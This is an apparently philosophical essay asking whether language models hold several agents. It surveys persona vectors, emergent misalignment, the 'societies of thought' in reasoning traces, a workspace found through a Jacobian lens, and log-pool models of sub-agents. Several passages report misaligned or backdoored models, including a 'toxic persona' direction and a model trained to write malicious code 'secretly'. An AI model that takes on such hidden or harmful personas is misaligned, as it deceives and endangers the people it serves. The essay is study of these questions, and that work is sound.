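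We would expect some of this from a single competent writer. A journalist who names one country as "cooler" in a newspaper and another in a Reddit thread may be judging what will suit each set of readers. Her goal would be the same each time, but the object of her choice would differ. This doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 also changed its answers about life expectancy in six of the ten comparisons, since the facts are the same for every reader. The shifts on factual traits were fairly small, but they suggest that the task influences the model's judgement as well as its style.

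Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's preferences as a family of stances, each belonging to a context. This description is compatible with one agent whose preferences change with its situation, and it counts against the view that every instance brings the same fixed values to every task. It isn't good evidence that each of the five contexts has its own agent, because by that reasoning a sixth context with its own answers would add a sixth agent.

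Prices allow a stricter check, because the answers to different questions have to add up. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and the fares are $300 and $280. She would gain $100 from the first flight and $60 from the second. If we then ask the model how much the second fare must change to make her indifferent between the flights, the consistent answer is a $40 cut. If the model's answer is a $90 cut, no single set of values can explain all three answers.

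Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind for flights, apartments and hotels. They averaged the answers over repeated questions, so random variation does not explain the inconsistencies. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results show inconsistent judgement rather than inconsistent goals.

The answers also came from separate calls to the model, so no instance had contradicted itself. A researcher could put all three figures into one conversation and ask whether they fit together. If the instance noticed the problem and corrected a figure, it would be doing what Rovane expects of a single agent with inconsistent attitudes. But the researcher would have to check that it also did this without being asked, because a model trained to follow instructions may revise any figure a user questions, including a correct one.

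## Evidence for sub-agents inside a language model

A language model's answers often don't show whether they came from one mechanism or from several working against each other. But researchers can examine a model far more closely than they can the smoker. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a series of stages called *layers*. Researchers can record the activations, then run the same request again with some of them changed to see what happens.

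The model had a 60 percent chance of answering the request about opening a locked door. For good evidence that two separate mechanisms are in conflict, an investigator would have to find one state that pushes towards complying and another that pushes towards refusing, both present just before the answer begins. She should also be able to weaken either state without weakening the other.

To show that the parts were agents, she would need to find that each had its own goal and information. A mechanism that made refusal more likely whenever the word "lock" appeared would be a part but not an agent. It would look more like an agent if it kept finding new ways to turn the conversation away from burglary, using information about the user that the rest of the model could not use.

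### Directions for character traits

Much recent work on the internals of language models concerns personas. We can think of the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point in a particular direction can make the model's text more flattering, for example, or more hostile.

*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can find one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

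v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To *steer* the model, they add a multiple of v while it writes:

new activation = old activation + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. If an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for flattering responses and (1, 2) for plain ones, v would be (4, 0). Setting α to 0.5 would add 2 to the first number and leave the second unchanged.

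Directions like these help explain *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to directions that represent misaligned characters, especially one the researchers labelled a "toxic persona". The model became more misaligned when they strengthened this direction and less misaligned when they weakened it. They could sometimes use it to detect misalignment before it appeared in the model's sampled answers.

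Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public weights using *sparse autoencoders*, which redescribe activations as combinations of simpler *features*. Training on harmful examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and could also reduce a misaligned model's rate of such answers almost to its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

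A direction found in a misaligned model might be a by-product of the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random sets of directions of the same size. This makes it more likely that the model had already learned to represent such characters and that the harmful training drew on those existing representations.

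*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default Assistant persona, its ordinary helpful character, to a single direction as well. Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the Assistant end of that direction, and some natural conversations make it drift away without anyone intending it.

### A trait, a style or an agent

Steering shows that a direction affects what the model does, but this doesn't establish that the direction is an agent, because things that aren't agents can also change behaviour. For example, alcohol makes some polite people rude, but we don't conclude from this that they have a second person inside them.

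Counting each direction as an agent would also give far too many agents. Researchers can make a persona vector for almost any trait they can describe. The textbook mentions a project that made ten from a standard five-dimension model of personality, one for each end of each dimension. If every vector were an agent, the number of agents in a language model would depend on how many traits researchers chose to describe.

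The Assistant Axis is easier to explain as one agent with a variable trait than as two agents. The model has one position along the axis at any moment, and a model halfway along it need not contain both a complete Assistant and a complete villain.

Some directions may represent only a style of wording rather than a trait. A "toxic" direction might make a model swear without making its advice any more harmful. An investigator could check this with cases where the tone doesn't match the aim, such as rude but accurate medical advice and courteous advice that would injure the patient. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a test that separates persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled. But a direction that produced courteous harm could still represent malice, a trait that a single agent can have.

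Personas in the same instance are also unlikely to have private information. Suppose a user tells the Assistant that a spare key is under a flowerpot, and a researcher then steers the model towards a burglar persona. The burglar will probably be able to use the key, because the model is still working from the same conversation. If so, the access test gives no reason to count the burglar and the Assistant as separate agents. If the burglar changed its plan when the researcher added a guard dog, that would be evidence of a goal on the causal definition of an agent. But the goal could belong to the whole model in its steered state, and we would have no reason to attribute it to the steering direction alone.

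Better evidence would show how a model keeps its personas apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves internal measures of this to future work. It also proposes testing whether harmful training can shift the Assistant towards harmful characters while leaving the model's other personas as distinct as before. A positive result would show that personas are separable to some extent, but not whether they are separate agents or roles that one system can play.

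### Debates in a model's reasoning

*Reasoning models* are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these often read like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without this training. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted events such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, and conflicts between perspectives.

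After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The judge also estimated the number of perspectives and described their personalities. It found five in the reasoning about a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker, and seven in an exercise about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One of the seven proposed new wordings, and another objected when a wording added ideas that were not in the original.

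Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 percent when there were four.

This is a fair test of whether the judge can tell debaters apart, but every debate had between two and eight participants, so it doesn't show what the judge would do with one person arguing with herself. The most important error in counting agents is mistaking one for several, and the judge might well count three people when a single essayist raises an objection, answers it and then has second thoughts.

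Kim and colleagues also found a feature inside a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, that tends to be active at expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". They steered this feature while the model solved puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and steering it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening the feature also produced output with more questions and answers, more conflicts of perspective and more checking of the work, and it activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

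In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same game. They rewarded it for correct answers and correct formatting, but not for conversation. Its output nonetheless included more self-questioning as its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. By the 120th training step, the judge found two characters in the output, who referred to themselves as "we". Models first trained on written dialogues also improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen models scored about 38 percent if they had started with dialogues and about 28 percent if they had started with monologues.

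These experiments are good evidence that conversational reasoning helps the models find answers, but much weaker evidence that the participants are agents. The surprise feature did not belong to any one participant, and steering it increased questions, conflicts and reconciliations together. To separate the sceptical checker from the character who proposes ideas, a researcher would have to remove the checker while leaving the other character's contributions intact.

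Even if she could, the characters seem to lack separate goals and information. They are all trying to solve the same problem, and whatever one writes becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one's words. A chess player who mutters "But then he takes my knight" is checking her own plan in much the same way. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. They also mention theories that ordinary human thought is an internalised conversation. If those theories are right, a test that counted the voices in someone's reasoning would find several agents in any person who thinks things through.

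How a model learned to produce debates does not settle how many agents it contains. *Latent Agents* (Yi, Mueller and Lee, 2026) describes a training procedure that makes a single model internalise a debate among several agents. The original debaters may have been separate, but the trained model could be one agent writing all the sides, as a novelist does.

### A workspace that many circuits share

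We can ask whether information inside a model is available in one place, instead of looking for separate characters. According to *global workspace theory*, an influential account of the human brain, many specialised processes work in parallel, mostly outside consciousness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with a similar function in Anthropic's Claude models. They reasoned that information in a workspace should be available for the model to put into words. So for each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final activations, from which it calculates the probability of each word. They averaged the effects over later positions in the text and over a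 thousand samples of text:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. The averaging picks out what the model could talk about in general, not just what it is about to say.

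In one example, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As the model counts, the lens shows words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the set of representations that the lens picks out. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppress the J-space, the model still writes fluently and recalls simple facts, but it struggles with more complex reasoning.

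Many circuits write to this shared format and read from it, which is evidence for a single centre under the access test. Another experiment supports this more directly. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. The improvement largely disappeared when they removed the representations that the training had added to the J-space, so the representations that guided what the model would say also guided what it did. By contrast, speech and action drew on different information in the split-brain patient who said "ring" while her left hand found a key.

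Some findings look more like inner conflict. When researchers wrote the opening of an answer that went against the model's preferences and had the model continue it, the lens showed the word "BUT". When the model played a character other than Claude, the lens showed it registering its own responses as fictional. In both cases, something in the activations conflicts with the text the model is producing at the same time.

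That meets part of the standard for two opposed states, but neither case is good evidence of a second agent. With the rewritten opening, the researchers produced the words that the model "objected" to, so the conflict was partly between the model and them, and the objection doesn't show that the model is divided. The role-playing model resembles an actor who remembers that he is on stage while he plays Hamlet, which one person can do.

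Gurnee and colleagues also studied models trained to have hidden faults. In one that would write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". These words appeared in the same workspace that the model uses for the rest of its reasoning, so they could come from either a single agent with a secret or a concealed sub-agent.

However, the lens could miss a second centre that influenced the model's actions but never its reports, because it finds information by looking for what the model is disposed to say. Similarly, a researcher who studied split-brain patients only by listening to them would miss most of what the right hemisphere knows. The lens also works best for ideas that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as only an approximate guide to the workspace.

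A shared workspace does not guarantee a single agent either, since two agents can share information. The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found no obviously separate processors competing for entry to the workspace, and information moves forward through the model's layers without the loops that the theory describes in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the Anthropic researchers, and the report changed partly in response.

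### Sub-agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) starts with a mathematical definition of an agent, whereas the work described so far looks for parts in a trained model. Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, and measure how much the agent favours an outcome by the logarithm of its probability. They choose this measure because training adjusts a language model to give high log probabilities to its training text.

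A larger agent combines its members by a weighted geometric mean, or *log pool*:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

Here P₁(o) is the probability the first member gives to outcome o, β₁ is that member's weight, and Z makes the results add up to 1. Multiplying gives each member something close to a veto, because an outcome to which one member gives almost no probability will have a low probability in the pool.

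Suppose a model either complies with a request or refuses. One member gives complying a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.4, and they have equal weight. The geometric means are √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 for complying and √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346 for refusing. Dividing 0.566 by their total, 0.912, gives a probability of about 0.62 for complying.

Lee and colleagues then ask whether the members gain by joining. A member's score is the average log probability that it gives to what happens, so scores closer to zero are better:

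| Member's probability of complying | Score if it acts alone | Score in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 0.4 | −0.67 | −0.76 |

Both members do worse under the compromise. A member's score improves when its favoured outcome becomes more likely, but the compromise makes complying less likely than the first member would and refusing less likely than the second would. If both members instead favoured complying, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the pool would comply about 71 percent of the time, so the 0.6 member would gain and the 0.8 member would lose. Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and two members who differ, one member cannot gain without the other losing.

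With three or more outcomes, pooling can benefit every member. Suppose two members each give a helpful answer a probability of 0.8. One gives a joke 0.19 and a lecture 0.01, and the other swaps those two probabilities. Their pool gives the helpful answer about 0.90, because the first member's 0.01 for the lecture and the second's 0.01 for the joke sharply reduce the pooled probabilities of both. Both members' scores improve from −0.54 to −0.51.

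These results depend heavily on treating a probability as a preference, but a forecaster who gives rain an 80 percent chance may be hoping for sunshine. Oddly, the member that complies 80 percent of the time would also get its best possible score if the model always complied, so by its own standard it would favour constant compliance over its own probabilities.

### Many sets of members for one output

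For counting sub-agents, the most important result in the paper is how easily any output can be split. With two outcomes, the pool depends only on the weighted average of the members' *log-odds*, where the odds of complying are its probability divided by the probability of refusing. In the example, the odds are 4 and 2/3. Their logarithms are 1.39 and −0.41, which average 0.49, and log-odds of 0.49 correspond to a probability of 0.62. Any other equally weighted pair with the same average gives the same output:

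| First member complies | Second member complies | Pool complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.62 |

The members agree completely in the top row and disagree almost completely in the bottom row. We could not tell which row is right from how often the model complies.

Lee and colleagues prove more generally that they can split any set of probabilities into as many different members as they like, as long as every outcome has some chance of happening. They can even choose some members in advance, such as one that tends to talk like a pirate, and find others that combine with them to give the original probabilities. Similarly, enough rankings can explain any record of choices. So a model's output fitting a pool of sub-agents is no evidence that the model contains them.

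Accepting only those splits in which every member gains would still leave infinitely many. Lee and colleagues also show that a member's gain changes smoothly as its probabilities change, so we could adjust two members slightly in opposite directions, keep the output the same, and still have every member gain.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the *Waluigi effect*, in which, according to some users, training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile character. The paper offers a mathematical explanation but does not report an experiment on a trained model.

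Suppose Luigi gives a polite answer a probability of 0.8, Waluigi gives it 0.2, and a neutral member gives it 0.5. With weights of 40, 20 and 40 percent, the pool is polite about 57 percent of the time. A developer then raises Luigi's weight to 50 percent but requires the model's behaviour to stay the same. If the extra weight comes from the neutral member, Waluigi's weight has to rise to 30 percent to offset Luigi's increase, which leaves the neutral member with 20 percent.

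The theorem extends this to cases where behaviour may change slightly. But Waluigi need not grow if Luigi's extra weight comes from another member that is just as polite. Lee and colleagues also state a special case in which Waluigi is the only member opposed to Luigi and none of the others loses weight. That case cannot arise, because the weights must add up to one, so any weight Luigi gained would have to come from Waluigi. A developer who trains a model to be more helpful usually wants its behaviour to change, so it is hard to justify in general the requirement that behaviour stay nearly constant.

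Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a small fixed amount of change to the model, bringing out Waluigi first and then suppressing him can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. The benefit comes from having another direction in which to change the model. If the existing directions allow a reduction of 3 units, and Waluigi adds an independent direction that would allow a reduction of 4 on its own, the best combination achieves √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the same amount of change. Any new direction related to the bad outcomes would help in the same way, whether or not it represented a character. Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for parts of the mathematics and need not correspond to any persona or circuit in a real model.

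A model's internal structure could narrow the choice of members. Many networks calculate their output by adding up scores from different components, which is equivalent to log pooling. Researchers can therefore use those components as the members instead of inventing members that fit the output. Ren, Lee and Kondor do this with Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*. They measure whether components gain or lose by being combined, first singly and then in groups chosen at random or by a search program. A grouping passes if combining its groups leaves none of them worse off by its own score.

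Ren and colleagues ask whether the measure is informative about real networks "independent of any subagent interpretation". It is sensible to ask this first, since a group of components could pass without having a goal or any information of its own. The measurements were stable when recalculated on text the researchers had set aside. Whether they carried over to a different collection of text depended on the model and on how finely the researchers had divided it. A group that holds together on one collection but not on another would be a poor candidate for an agent, because an agent should persist when the subject changes.
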